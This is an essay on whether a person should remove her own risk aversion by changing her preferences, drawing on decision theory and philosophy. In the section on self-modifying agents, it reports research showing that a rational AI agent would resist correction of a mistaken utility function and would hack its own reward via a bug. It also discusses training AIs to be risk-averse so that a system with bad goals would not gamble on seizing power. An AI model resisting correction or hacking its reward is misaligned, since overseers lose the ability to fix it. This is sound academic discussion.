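# Should Risk Aversion Be Removed by Changing One's Own Preferences?

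## What risk aversion is, and what it would mean to remove it

Risk aversion, in economics and decision theory, is the preference for a sure amount of some good over a gamble that yields the same amount on average. People show it when they insure their houses, or when they choose a steady salary over a job whose pay could be much higher or much lower. Some of them wish they were less risk averse. Suppose a woman with a salaried job wants to found a company. She thinks it is worth trying, but she fears that it will fail and wishes she feared this less. Should she try to remove her risk aversion by changing her own preferences, or is there something wrong with the wish itself?

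There are four competing answers to this question. The first is that wanting to remove one's own risk aversion is incoherent, because a preference is by definition what a person tries to satisfy, so someone who overrides her risk aversion defeats herself. The second is that her fear is an obstacle to getting what she wants, and she would do well to lose it. The third is that caring especially about how badly things could go is perfectly reasonable, and she should keep her risk aversion. The fourth is that changing a preference might be a means like any other, which she can adopt because it serves preferences she already has. How plausible each answer seems depends a good deal on what "risk aversion" and "preference" mean, and both terms are used in several ways.

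### The standard model

Suppose a coin toss pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails. The average payout is £50, and a person who would rather have £50 for certain is averse to this risk. More generally, Stefánsson and Bradley, in *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), define a person as risk-averse about a good if she prefers any given quantity of it for sure to any gamble with that quantity as its average.

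Economists usually model this with a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher average number (its "expected utility"). Let utility be the square root of the money in pounds. The toss then has an expected utility of

½ × √0 + ½ × √100 = 5,

while £50 for sure has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. So she takes the £50. The sure sum with a utility of exactly 5 is £25, and this is the certainty equivalent of the toss: the sure amount that she finds exactly as good as the gamble. She would take £26 in place of the toss and would turn down £24.

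This calculation weights each outcome by its probability, one half, so the whole effect comes from the shape of the curve. The first £25 adds 5 units of utility, and the next £75 adds only 5 more. A person who swaps £25 for the toss is equally likely to lose or gain 5 units, so she doesn't mind either way. A curve like this, which rises by ever smaller steps, is concave. The certainty equivalent also depends on her existing wealth. If she already has £10,000 and the square root applies to her total wealth, the certainty equivalent of the same toss is £49.94, because the curve is almost straight over so small a stretch.

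In this model, risk aversion comes from how much extra money matters to a person, not from a dislike of risk. In *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, the economist David Friedman compares two jobs, one paying $60,000 a year and the other paying $20,000 or $100,000 with equal odds. Most people would take the first, he argues, because people buy the more important things first, so the dollars between $20,000 and $60,000 buy more important things than the dollars between $60,000 and $100,000. Someone who is averse to risk in dollars may still seek it in years of life. Friedman imagines a patient who will die in fifteen years without an operation that, with equal odds, gives her thirty years or kills her at once. She wants above all to raise children, which takes more than fifteen years, so she chooses the operation. The founder's case also involves several goods (income, years of work, the company itself),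 and her attitude to risk may differ among them.

The justification for using such numbers at all comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets out a version of its conditions:

- The person can compare any two gambles (completeness).
- If she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity).
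- If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity).
- What two gambles have in common makes no difference to which she prefers (independence).
- Only the overall probability of each outcome matters to her, however many stages the gamble has (reduction).

If her preferences meet these conditions, we can assign each outcome a utility so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Her preferences determine these utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit.

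The utilities are derived from her ranking of gambles. Stefánsson's example is a person who likes apples best, then bananas, then citrus fruit. If she finds a banana exactly as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of an apple and a 25% chance of citrus fruit, the banana sits three quarters of the way up the scale from citrus fruit to apple. The theorem guarantees that the square-root curve fits her choices among gambles, but not that it measures how much each pound matters to her apart from any gamble. That extra money matters less to her is a further claim about her psychology, though often a plausible one. Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002) recalls that the economist Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept", and that Leonard Savage, who helped to found the modern theory, warned against confusing the von Neumann–Morgenstern function with utility in situations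 without risk.

### Three things that go by the name

Many philosophers find this a strange account of risk aversion. Schwarz, in the lecture chapter *Risk*, points out that someone who loves the thrill of risk could still get less and less from each further pound, and that someone who values every penny equally could still avoid risks. Stefánsson and Bradley retell Bengt Hansson's story about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of and turns down an even chance of having three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler replies that this is nonsense, since he has trained himself to be neutral about risk. He says a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him, so he would be risking a copy he values for almost no gain.

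The same cautious choice can have at least three different causes. For example, three people might each swap the coin toss above for exactly £25, but for different reasons.

Ruth has the square-root utility function. Omar cares about every pound equally, but when he ranks gambles, he gives the worse outcome of an even toss a weight of three quarters and the better outcome one quarter, so the toss is worth 0.75 × £0 + 0.25 × £100 = £25 to him. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for people like Omar, who put extra weight on a gamble's worse outcomes, apart from how good those outcomes are. Ines cares about every pound equally and weighs both outcomes equally, so the toss ought to be worth £50 to her. But she dreads the moments while the coin is in the air and would pay £25 to avoid them.

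The three behave identically when offered only this one toss. But if each had £10,000 in the bank, Ruth would want £49.94 for the toss, while Omar and Ines would still settle for £25. A pill that stopped the dread would raise the value of the toss to £50 for Ines but would not change it for the other two.

Removing Ruth's risk aversion would mean changing how much additional money matters to her, until the hundredth pound counted for as much as the first. Removing Omar's would mean changing how heavily the worse outcomes weigh in his ranking, without changing how he values money. Ines would lose an emotion but could keep her view of money and of chances.

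There is some reason to think that concave utility does not fully explain real people's caution. Suppose that the curve is the only source of a person's caution, and that she would turn down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 at any level of wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, as Stefánsson reports the result, she must then also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. A curve that bends enough to explain reluctance over $100 has to bend absurdly by the time it reaches large sums. Rabin suggested loss aversion instead, a stronger response to losses than to gains of the same size, measured from where the person now stands. His result still allows for Ruth's kind of caution when a salary or a life's savings are at stake, which is closer to the founder's situation than a $100 bet.

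Philosophers disagree about what Omar would give up by removing his kind of caution. Buchak holds that the weighting measures how a person structures the realization of his aims, and that it is neither a belief nor a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley argue against this with the example of Ann and Bob, who value money in the same way. Ann will pay up to $5 for an even chance of $10 or nothing, but Bob will pay at most $3. Bob would rather have $5 than the bet, and he acts to bring that about by refusing bets and hedging the ones he has. People behave this way toward things they desire, so Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that an attitude to risk is itself a desire about how chances are spread. If they are right, Omar would lose something he wants, whereas on Buchak's view he would pursue the same things in a different way.

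Ines fits awkwardly into the standard model. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that a "specific utility of gambling" could not be formulated within their framework without contradiction, and Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, complains that people often misread the theory because they forget that it disregards the pleasure or displeasure of gambling itself. Wakker, Diecidue and Schmidt, in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, prove that adding a liking or disliking of risk to the model almost unavoidably breaks either transitivity or stochastic dominance, the principle that a person should not turn down a gamble that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of prize. Ines violates stochastic dominance when she chooses between £50 for sure and a toss that pays £50 or £60. She values the toss at £30, its £55 average minus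 £25 for her dread, so she takes the £50 even though the toss could never have paid her less.

Her choice looks less peculiar if the dread counts as part of the outcome. Schwarz suggests rewriting the outcomes to include such feelings, so that one becomes, say, "£0 and considerable frustration". This doesn't cover every case. If the draw takes place after her death and the money goes to her children, she won't feel anything, yet she might still want the safe option for them. Schwarz also proposes including in the outcome the fact that she chose a risky option when a safe one was available. But if she cares about that fact for its own sake, her caution no longer comes only from fear.

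### What is chosen, what is ranked and what is felt

"Preference" is just as ambiguous. Some economists, following Paul Samuelson, have wanted to define preferring an option as tending to choose it. If the founder has kept her salaried job for three years, then by that standard she prefers the job.

Now suppose she thinks through both lives, given what she knows about the odds, and judges that founding the company would be better. That judgment is a preference in another sense, a comparative evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* starts from this sense, taking "better" and "equal in value to" as the basic notions. People can have preferences of this kind even between outcomes they can't choose. Someone with a lottery ticket, for example, prefers winning to losing.

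When she opens her resignation letter to finish it, she also feels a pull toward staying where she is. A pull has a certain strength at a given moment, and it can be outweighed. Her choice and her judgment about which option is better both rank one option over another, which is what decision theorists ordinarily mean by a preference. A pull, by contrast, can tip a ranking one way or the other. In everyday speech all three are "what she wants", and she can want the job in two of these senses and the company in the third.

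The founder's wish to fear failure less is different again, because it is about her own attitudes. A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, gives everyday examples, such as people who wish they preferred exercise to overeating, or enjoyed coffee more than alcohol. In his formal model, to prefer a preference is to prefer *behaving as if* one held it. He distinguishes this from preferences about a person's desires, using the example of a wife who finds the dishes undone. She may mind that her husband chose to leave them. She may also mind that he dislikes doing them, and would still mind that if he did them willingly every night. The founder could likewise wish that she acted as a bolder person would, or that she weren't afraid, and getting one wouldn't guarantee the other.

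She could also do this in more than one way. Suppose Ruth, with her square-root curve, has to choose between the coin toss and £30 for sure. She prefers the £30, which has a utility of about 5.48 against 5 for the toss. If she takes the toss anyway, she *overrides* her preference. She still has the old ranking, and by that ranking she has given up £30 for something worth £25 to her. If she instead comes to care about every pound equally, she has *changed* her preference. The toss is now worth £50 to her and she takes it without conflict, although it remains the worse choice by her old ranking. The arithmetic doesn't settle which ranking to use in judging the change.

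Ines could also learn to *manage* the emotion. Suppose that with practice the dread shrinks until she would pay only £5 to avoid it. The toss is then worth £45 to her, so she chooses it over the £30. Whether her preference has changed depends on what "preference" means. She makes a different choice and feels less drawn to safety, but she values money and weighs chances as she did before.

The meaning of "preference" matters even more for overriding one. If a preference is whatever a person chooses, Ruth cannot override hers, because taking the toss shows that she preferred it. She can override it only if "preference" means something that a choice can go against, either her judgment about which option is better or the pull she feels toward the £30.

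## The objection that overriding one's own preferences is incoherent

Two different arguments, easily confused, could lead someone to call the founder's wish incoherent. The first is that her preferences are by definition whatever she tries to satisfy, so she has nothing left with which to oppose them. The second is that although she could change her preferences, she could never see a reason to, because she has to judge the change by the preferences she has now.

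### The definitional version

The argument from meaning goes as follows.

1. A person's preferences are, by definition, what she tries to satisfy when she acts.
2. The founder's risk aversion is one of her preferences.
3. So whenever she acts, her risk aversion is part of what she is trying to satisfy.
4. Anything that moved her to act against it would be something else she was trying to satisfy, and so would be another of her preferences.
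5. What she prefers overall is the result of weighing all her preferences together, including her risk aversion.
6. So she has no standpoint outside her preferences from which to oppose them. If she tries to act against her overall preference, she is trying to do what she is trying not to do. If she acts boldly and succeeds, then boldness was her overall preference all along.

The fourth and fifth steps already allow for the natural reply that the founder is ambitious as well as cautious, and that her ambition gives her a reason to override her caution. If she keeps the salaried job, she has weighed her ambition against her caution and the caution was stronger. Anyone who then tells her to override her caution for the sake of her ambition is telling her to count the ambition twice.

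### The evaluative version

The other argument doesn't depend on a definition.

1. A person judges her options, including the option of changing her preferences, by the preferences she has when she judges.
2. A change in her preferences matters to her only through the choices it would lead her to make later.
3. If she stays as she is, she will later choose whatever is best by her present preferences.
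4. If she changes, she will sometimes choose something else from the same options.
5. By her present preferences, the changed self's choice can't be better than the one she would have made, and it will be worse unless the two options tie.
6. So she never has a reason to make the change, and she has a reason to refuse it whenever it would lead her to a worse choice.

On this view, the founder can change her preferences without contradiction, but she would be arranging for her future self to make choices that she now thinks are bad.

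The crucial fifth step has a very short proof. Let U(x) be the expected utility of an option x according to her present utility function. Let a be the option she will choose if she stays as she is, and b the option her changed self would choose. Both come from the same set of options, and a has the highest U in that set. So

U(a) ≥ U(b).

The two sides are equal only if the changed self picks the same option or one that ties with it. The result also holds if she doesn't know which decision she will face. Suppose that she will face set 1 with probability p₁, set 2 with probability p₂, and so on, and that these probabilities are the same whether or not she changes. Multiplying each inequality by its probability and adding them up gives

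p₁U(a₁) + p₂U(a₂) + … ≥ p₁U(b₁) + p₂U(b₂) + …

Ruth, who has a square-root utility curve, would choose £36 for sure over the coin toss for £100, because the £36 has a utility of 6 and the toss has an expected utility of 5. If she first took a pill that made her care about every pound equally, she would value the toss at £50 and choose it. Her average winnings would rise from £36 to £50, but she doesn't currently rank gambles by average winnings. By her present curve, her expected utility would fall from 6 to 5, so she refuses the pill. She would pay up to £11 to avoid it, since that would leave her with £25 for sure, which is as good to her as the toss.

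The pill makes no difference to many of the choices she might face:

| Sure sum on offer | Ruth's choice now | Her choice after the pill | Loss by her present utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | the toss (5) | the toss (5) | 0 |
| £36 | £36 (6) | the toss (5) | 1 |
| £60 | £60 (7.75) | £60 (7.75) | 0 |

If she thinks the three offers are equally likely, the pill leaves her a third of a unit worse off on average. It changes her choice only when the sure sum is between £25 and £50, and the new choice is always worse by her present standard.

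Ruth may end up richer in the long run if she takes every toss, but she doesn't need new preferences to take more of them. Suppose she starts with nothing, faces the same choice twice, and cares about the square root of her total winnings. Two sure payments of £36 would give her a utility of 8.49. After the pill she would toss both times, for an expected utility of 8.54. Her best plan without the pill is to toss first, then toss again if she wins and take the £36 if she loses, which gives 9.04. Her existing preferences therefore lead her to accept a toss that she would turn down if it were the only one.

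I would put more weight on a different worry, which is that the proof works equally well in the other direction.

A person who cares about every pound equally might consider a pill that would give her Ruth's curve. She values the toss at £50, but after taking the pill she would accept £36 instead. By her current standard she would lose £14, so she should refuse the pill too. The proof therefore supports keeping whatever preferences a person starts with, not risk aversion in particular. Someone who started with a taste for ruinous gambles would have the same argument for keeping it.

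### Gandhi's pill and the self-modification theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, illustrates the evaluative version with an imagined Gandhi, who doesn't want people to die. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows would make him want to kill. He expects that taking it would lead him to murder people, which he now regards as terrible, so he refuses. It makes no difference to him that he would approve of the murders afterwards.

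In a post on the forum LessWrong, erratio imagines a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi without changing his other values, and asks whether anything, such as a serial killer hiding under his bed, could persuade him to take it. In an emergency like this, his present values might give him a reason to take the pill, but ordinarily he seems clearly right to refuse it.

Gandhi's choices, judgment and feelings all count against the pill that would make him want to murder. The founder, however, judges that starting the company would be better, and changing her preferences would remove the fear that keeps her from doing so. Gandhi wrote in his autobiography that as a young barrister he was too nervous to cross-examine a witness. He could have taken a pill for his nervousness without betraying anything he valued.

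Researchers have also applied the argument to artificial agents that can rewrite themselves. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued informally that such agents would try to preserve their utility functions. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave a proof. At each step, his agent picks an action and the rule for making its next pick. It evaluates a rule by the total utility it expects from following it, discounting later utility by a constant factor per step. Hibbard showed that this agent always picks its existing rule again. If it ever switched, the new rule would have to do strictly better from some later point onward, but the existing rule already selects the best available action and rule at every point.

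Hibbard assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its rule only when the new rule is strictly better. Without the second assumption, an agent could switch to a new rule whenever two rules tied.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, removed that requirement and showed how much depends on the way an agent evaluates its future. They compare three kinds of agent, and Ruth could resemble any of them:

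- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future outcome by the utility function it will have at the time. The best thing it can do is adopt a function that gives every outcome the top score. A hedonistic Ruth would happily take a pill that made losing feel as good as winning.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but predicts its future as if no change to itself could affect its later choices. It is indifferent to such changes and may make a disastrous one by accident. An ignorant Ruth would swallow the pill without realising that she would then take the toss.
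- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts what its changed self would do. A realistic Ruth refuses the pill.

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and stops caring about chess, while a realistic agent sees that it would then play badly and leaves its utility function alone. Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will choose equally well by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as one that lets it compute the same decisions faster.

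The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it. It also assumes that each change affects the agent's utility and observations only through the actions it leads to. This second assumption is doubtful for people. Ines, who dreads waiting while the coin is in the air, would benefit from losing the dread even if she never chose differently.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't establish that an agent *ought* to judge the future by its present utility function. Realistic agents do so by definition, and Everitt and colleagues themselves call it "nearly tautological" that such agents perform well by that standard. The hedonistic agent uses a different standard but doesn't miscalculate. Still, its standard is hard to recommend to Ruth, because expected utility theory doesn't fix the zero point or unit of each utility function. She therefore has no way to compare a score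 of 6 on her present scale with a score of 50 on her future one. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem only by stipulating that every utility function takes values between 0 and 1.

The realistic agent also has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues point out that if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it would resist correction. And if they meant its utility function to change as it learned, it would want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learned. A person who followed the same policy would avoid any education or friendship that might change what she cared about. Most people don't live like this, and it isn't obvious that they are being irrational.

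Whether an agent would keep its attitude to risk matters for a recent proposal in AI safety. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that a system with bad goals would prefer a modest, likely payment to a less likely chance of seizing power. With the utility function they use as an example, a 51% chance of $394 beats a 50% chance of any sum. Thornley and MacAskill think such a system probably wouldn't reason its way out of this attitude. Its preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so no series of trades, each acceptable to it, could leave it with a sure loss. Unlike Ruth, who accepts a first toss when she knows a second is coming, a system with their utility function that turns down a gamble once will also turn down any number of independent repetitions.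 *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can instil the attitude in the first place, and Thornley and MacAskill report that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones.

### Does the definition rule anything out?

The evaluative version is valid for someone whose present preferences oppose the change. The definitional version is meant to establish the stronger claim that opposing one's own preferences makes no sense. Whether it succeeds depends on which kind of preference it concerns.

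If preferring an option just means choosing it, nobody can override a preference. A founder who takes a pill that removes her risk aversion prefers, by this definition, to take it, so the definition doesn't rule out taking it. The objection that overriding a preference is incoherent then means only that it never happens, which doesn't help her decide what to do.

If her preferences are instead the rankings she makes on reflection, she can override them, and doing so is a kind of failure. But her fear may not be one of those preferences. If she doesn't count the fear as a reason when she compares the two lives, she can act against it and still do what she prefers. Ruth, by contrast, ranks £36 above the toss on reflection, so she would defeat herself by taking the toss.

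The definitional version of the objection is even weaker if preferences are felt wants. In *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences*, a therapist argues that wants are experiences, which can't be mistaken the way beliefs can, and that reasoning comes in only when a person decides what to do about them. This gives the founder an answer to anyone who calls her fear stupid. But the essay also accepts that a person's wants may conflict and that she may not endorse acting on all of them. On this view, the founder has plenty of other wants that could give her reason to oppose her fear, perhaps including a wish to be rid of it.

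Ruth also needn't be trying to satisfy her risk aversion, which is a feature of how she ranks gambles. When she takes the £36, she is trying to get money for things she needs. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right that an attitude to risk can be a desire about how chances are spread, then Omar, who gives extra weight to worse outcomes, may be trying to satisfy his risk aversion. But that is a claim about Omar's psychology, and it doesn't follow from the definition of "preference".

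### The revealed-preference reply

Economists who identify preference with choice do so partly because they can observe what people choose, whereas they have to take people's word for what they feel or judge. If the founder has told her friends for three years that she would rather run a company, but has turned down every chance to start one, an economist might reasonably doubt what she says.

Amartya Sen criticised this approach in *Rational Fools* (1977). He complained that economists give each person a single ranking and expect it to describe her choices, her interests, her welfare and her view of what should be done, although these can differ. A person may knowingly choose what is worse for herself out of commitment. If the founder stays because she promised her employer two more years, we can infer little from her choice about which life she would rather have.

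Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), stresses that choices also depend on beliefs. The founder might stay in her job only because she wrongly believes that no bank would lend to her. She would make the same choice as someone who loved the job, but with the opposite preference. Hausman takes preferences to be total comparative evaluations, meaning rankings that reflect everything the person considers relevant. By that standard, her dread is part of her preferences if she counts it as a reason against founding the company, but seems not to be if it merely stops her from posting her resignation letter.

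Johanna Thoma answers the point about beliefs in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She accepts that the theorist has to describe the options as the person sees them, which means saying something about the person's mind. But she argues that the theorist can do this and still treat the person's ranking of those options as a summary of how that person chooses. The mistaken founder turned down the option "try to start a company without a loan", and her choice does show how she ranks that option.

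The theorist can also answer the charge that the choice reading forbids nothing, because a pattern of choices can be inconsistent even though a single choice can't. Samuelson required that if a person picks tea when she could have had coffee, she doesn't pick coffee on another occasion when she could have had tea. Suppose Ruth takes £36 whenever she can choose between £36 and the toss. One evening she swallows the pill, knowing that its only effect will be to make her take the toss instead of £36 the next morning. She has in effect picked the toss over the £36, which is inconsistent with all her other choices. The theorist can object to this without asking what she feels or judges best.

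This seems to me the best defence of the definitional version,

 and it brings that version close to the evaluative one. But it works only if the toss Ruth refuses and the toss she takes after the pill are the same option. For Ines they aren't, because she would face one with dread and the other calmly, and preferring the calm toss to £36 is consistent with preferring £36 to the dreaded one. Sen makes a similar point in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two, has not contradicted himself if he is trying to be polite. To tell whether two choices conflict, we need to know what the person was trying to do, and the choices alone may not reveal it.

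Even when the choices do conflict, Ruth can become consistent by giving up either one. She could refuse the pill and go on taking the £36, or she could swallow it and take the toss from then on. On the evaluative version, she should refuse, because her ranking of £36 above the toss is the standard for judging the pill. That is reasonable for Ruth, who has no other ranking to appeal to. But the founder's considered judgment conflicts with her three years of cautious choices, and the proof can't establish which of them is the standard.

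## The view that fear of risk works against what a person wants

The founder judges that starting the company would be better than keeping her salaried job, but fear stops her from sending her resignation letter. She wouldn't say that she prefers the job. In her own view, she has spent three years giving in to a feeling she doesn't agree with.

Suppose that on her own scale the job scores 50, a successful company 100 and a failed one 30, and that she puts the chance of success at 40%. The scores already reflect how much money, time and reputation matter to her. The company's expected score is

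0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58,

which is 8 points better than the job, and yet she stays in the job.

If this considered ranking is the standard, the evaluative argument no longer counts against the founder's wish. That argument rests on the assumption that a person who stays as she is will later choose whatever is best by her present preferences. This is true of Ruth, but the founder, if she stays as she is, will keep the job and get 50, when without the fear she would get 58. So by the same kind of calculation that led Ruth to refuse her pill, the founder should take one, provided that it removes the fear without changing her scores.

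### Taking sides among one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained how a person can side with one of her desires against another in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and he defines a person's will as the first-order desire that moves her to act. She has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her.

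Frankfurt's main example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. The man wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The craving is too strong, so he takes the drug every time, but he can sensibly say that he took it against his will. Frankfurt compares him with another addict, whom he calls a "wanton", who has the same two desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. The wanton may still plan very cleverly how to get the drug.

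The founder resembles the addict who hates his addiction. She wants to stay safe and she wants to start the company, but she wants to act on the second desire. This answers the objection that appealing to her ambition counts it twice, because the strength of a desire is separate from whether she wants to act on it. When fear keeps her in the job, her choice shows which desire was stronger, but not which one she wanted to be stronger. *Bad Coffee and the Meaning of Rationality*, an essay on whether tastes can be irrational, objects to defining preference by choice for this reason. Under that definition, an addict who wants to quit but keeps using must prefer the drug, which "dissolves the notion of internal conflict".

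Some wishes to be bolder don't fit this account. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, but who doesn't want to take it. By contrast, someone who wants a desire to move him to act must already have that desire. The founder already wants to start a company. Someone who has no venture in mind and only wants to know what boldness feels like is closer to the doctor, and his caution isn't keeping him from anything he wants to do.

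The economist Sen proposed a related idea in *Rational Fools*. After criticizing the single ranking, he suggested that a person can also rank her rankings. The founder has one ranking that describes what she does, which puts the job first, and another that she makes on reflection, which puts the company first. If she ranks the second above the first, she doesn't contradict either, because she is comparing the rankings and not the options themselves.

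A ranking of rankings can also include more than two sets of preferences. The founder might put her considered ranking at the top, her present caution below it, and the preferences of someone with no fear of risk at the bottom. She would then have reason to refuse a drug that made her fearless about everything, even though she wants to be less afraid. Silva-Leander (2024), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, tries to connect such rankings with observable behaviour by looking for versions of the revealed-preference axiom that are consistent with Sen's criticism.

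### What the fear could be

Frankfurt and Sen explain how she can oppose her fear without contradiction. Whether she should oppose it depends on what the fear is.

Her fear could be evidence of a danger she has underrated. Perhaps she has half noticed that similar companies keep closing, and hasn't allowed for this in her estimate. If the real chance of success is 25%, the company scores only 47.5 and the job is better. The two are equal when the chance is about 29%.

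Experimental evidence supports taking fear seriously as information. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) describe a card game that the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators gave to patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex and to people without brain damage. Two of the four decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but the $100 decks also contained occasional losses so large that they lost money on average. With experience, the people without brain damage began to sweat slightly before they drew from a $100 deck, but the patients did not. The patients also went back to those decks sooner after a loss and often went "bankrupt", although they reportedly understood the game and wanted to win. However, Loewenstein and colleagues add that if the risky decks had paid more on average, the patients would have done better than the people who were afraid.

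If the founder's fear might be evidence, she should investigate. She could ask people who have run similar companies how many failed and why, then redo her estimate. If the chance of success turns out to be 25%, she should stay where she is. If it stays near 40% after careful checking, her fear probably doesn't contain information she lacks.

The fear could instead be an unpleasant experience that counts against running the company. Suppose that running it would mean two years of dread, which would lower its score by 10 points, to 48. She then prefers the job on reflection, and she isn't being irrational when she keeps it. The philosopher Alexander Pruss gives an example from his own life. Brain-eating amoebae kill about one person every 1.2 years in Texas, but if he put his head under water in a Texas lake, he would worry for a week and a half, and the swim wouldn't be worth it. He doesn't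 count this as risk aversion in the technical sense, because the worry is itself one of the swim's bad effects.

In that case the founder should include the dread in her comparison and then see whether she can reduce it without too much money or trouble. Getting rid of it completely would be worth 8 points to her, not the full 10, because if she kept the dread she would choose the job at 50 over the company at 48. Therapy would be worthwhile if the money and trouble it took came to 5 points, but not if they came to 9.

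Finally, the fear could affect what she does without changing her evaluation, so the scores remain 58 and 50. Her estimate of the odds is sound and she expects the dread to fade within a week of resigning, but she still can't send the letter.

This is the only case in which the fear keeps her from getting what she prefers. If she acts against it, she gains 8 points. If she had acted against a fear that was good evidence, she would have exchanged 50 points for 47.5, and if she had ignored 10 points' worth of dread, 50 for 48. She has already checked the odds and counted the dread, so she can stop deliberating and find a way to act. She could give a friend the letter to post on a fixed date, or get the kind of treatment for the fear that clinicians use for phobias.

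Her actual fear may be partly an accurate judgment of the venture's odds and partly dread that fairly counts against it. If checking lowers her estimate of the chance of success to 38% and she expects 3 points' worth of dread, the company scores 53.6. Her fear would still be an obstacle if it kept her in the job.

### Risk as feelings

Loewenstein and colleagues argue that fear often moves people to act in ways that their own evaluation doesn't support. They distinguish *anticipated* emotions, such as the regret that a person expects to feel if she loses, from *anticipatory* emotions, such as the fear that she feels while she is deciding. Standard theories can treat expected regret as part of an outcome. The risk-as-feelings hypothesis is that fear felt at the time of the decision also affects behaviour directly. On this hypothesis, fear responds to different things than a person's judgment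 of the risk does, and when the two diverge, fear often determines what she does.

One difference is that fear responds poorly to probability. In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, reported by Loewenstein and colleagues, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of receiving a brief but painful electric shock. As the chance of losing $20 rose from 1% to 99%, the amount participants would pay rose from $1 to $18. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. Physiological measurements show a similar pattern. People's arousal before a possible shock depends on its severity but hardly on its probability, unless that probability is zero.

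This shows that people's fear doesn't always match how large they judge a risk to be, but it doesn't show that the participants acted against their preferences. If waiting for a possible shock is nearly as unpleasant at a 1% chance as at a 99% chance, someone might sensibly pay $7 mainly to avoid the wait.

A finding about insurance is harder to explain this way. People were willing to pay more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance that covered death from all causes. The all-causes policy covers terrorism too, so no estimate of the danger could make the terrorism policy worth more. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the vivid images that terrorism brings to mind.

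Fear also grows as an event approaches, even if the person's estimate of the danger doesn't change. Ned Welch, one of the co-authors, offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 declined. When the time came, six of the nine backed out, but none of the 49 changed their minds. The six may have given in to a fear they disagreed with, but they may also have realised that telling the joke would be more unpleasant than they had expected.

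In a second experiment, some of the students watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before first deciding whether to tell a joke. Of the 32 who saw the clip, 6% agreed, compared with 33% of the 30 who didn't. This seems to me the closest of these findings to the founder's complaint, because a horror film has no bearing on how well a joke will go or how embarrassing it will be a week later. But the numbers are very small, about two students against ten. By the day itself, the figures had fallen to 0% and 13%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

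Pruss suggests another way to tell whether people avoid risks because worrying is unpleasant. If they do, they should be more reluctant to take risks that will be settled in the distant future, since those leave more time for worrying. He observes that most people are instead more reluctant when a risk will be settled soon, and concludes that they aren't simply weighing the unpleasantness of worry. But this conclusion depends on worry building up fairly steadily. In one experiment, people who expected a shock in twelve minutes had lower heart rates than people who expected it in three or six. If most worry comes shortly before the event, a longer wait may not add much.

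### A value or a rule of thumb?

The founder thinks her caution gets in the way of her values, while others consider risk aversion one of a person's values. Two commenters on an internet forum once argued about whether it is a terminal value, which people want for its own sake, or a rule of thumb they would gladly give up.

The first commenter pointed out that people tend to choose saving 50 lives for certain over an even chance of saving 100. When pressed, they can't give much of a reason except that they value not taking risks. The second replied that the same reasoning would turn almost any cognitive bias into a value. This commenter thought that people use risk aversion as a rule of thumb because they lack good intuitions about the long run, and bet that they would happily become less risk-averse if shown that this served their other preferences, as readers of self-help books already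 try to do.

The example doesn't show as much as the first commenter wanted. Both options save 50 lives on average, so someone who cares about every life equally loses nothing by choosing the certain 50. A more revealing test would offer an even chance of saving 120 and ask people whether they still want the certain 50 once they see that it saves ten fewer lives on average. The second commenter's bet is also rather safe. Almost anyone would accept a change that had been shown to serve their other preferences, but the founder can't be shown that before she resigns, because she can only know the odds.

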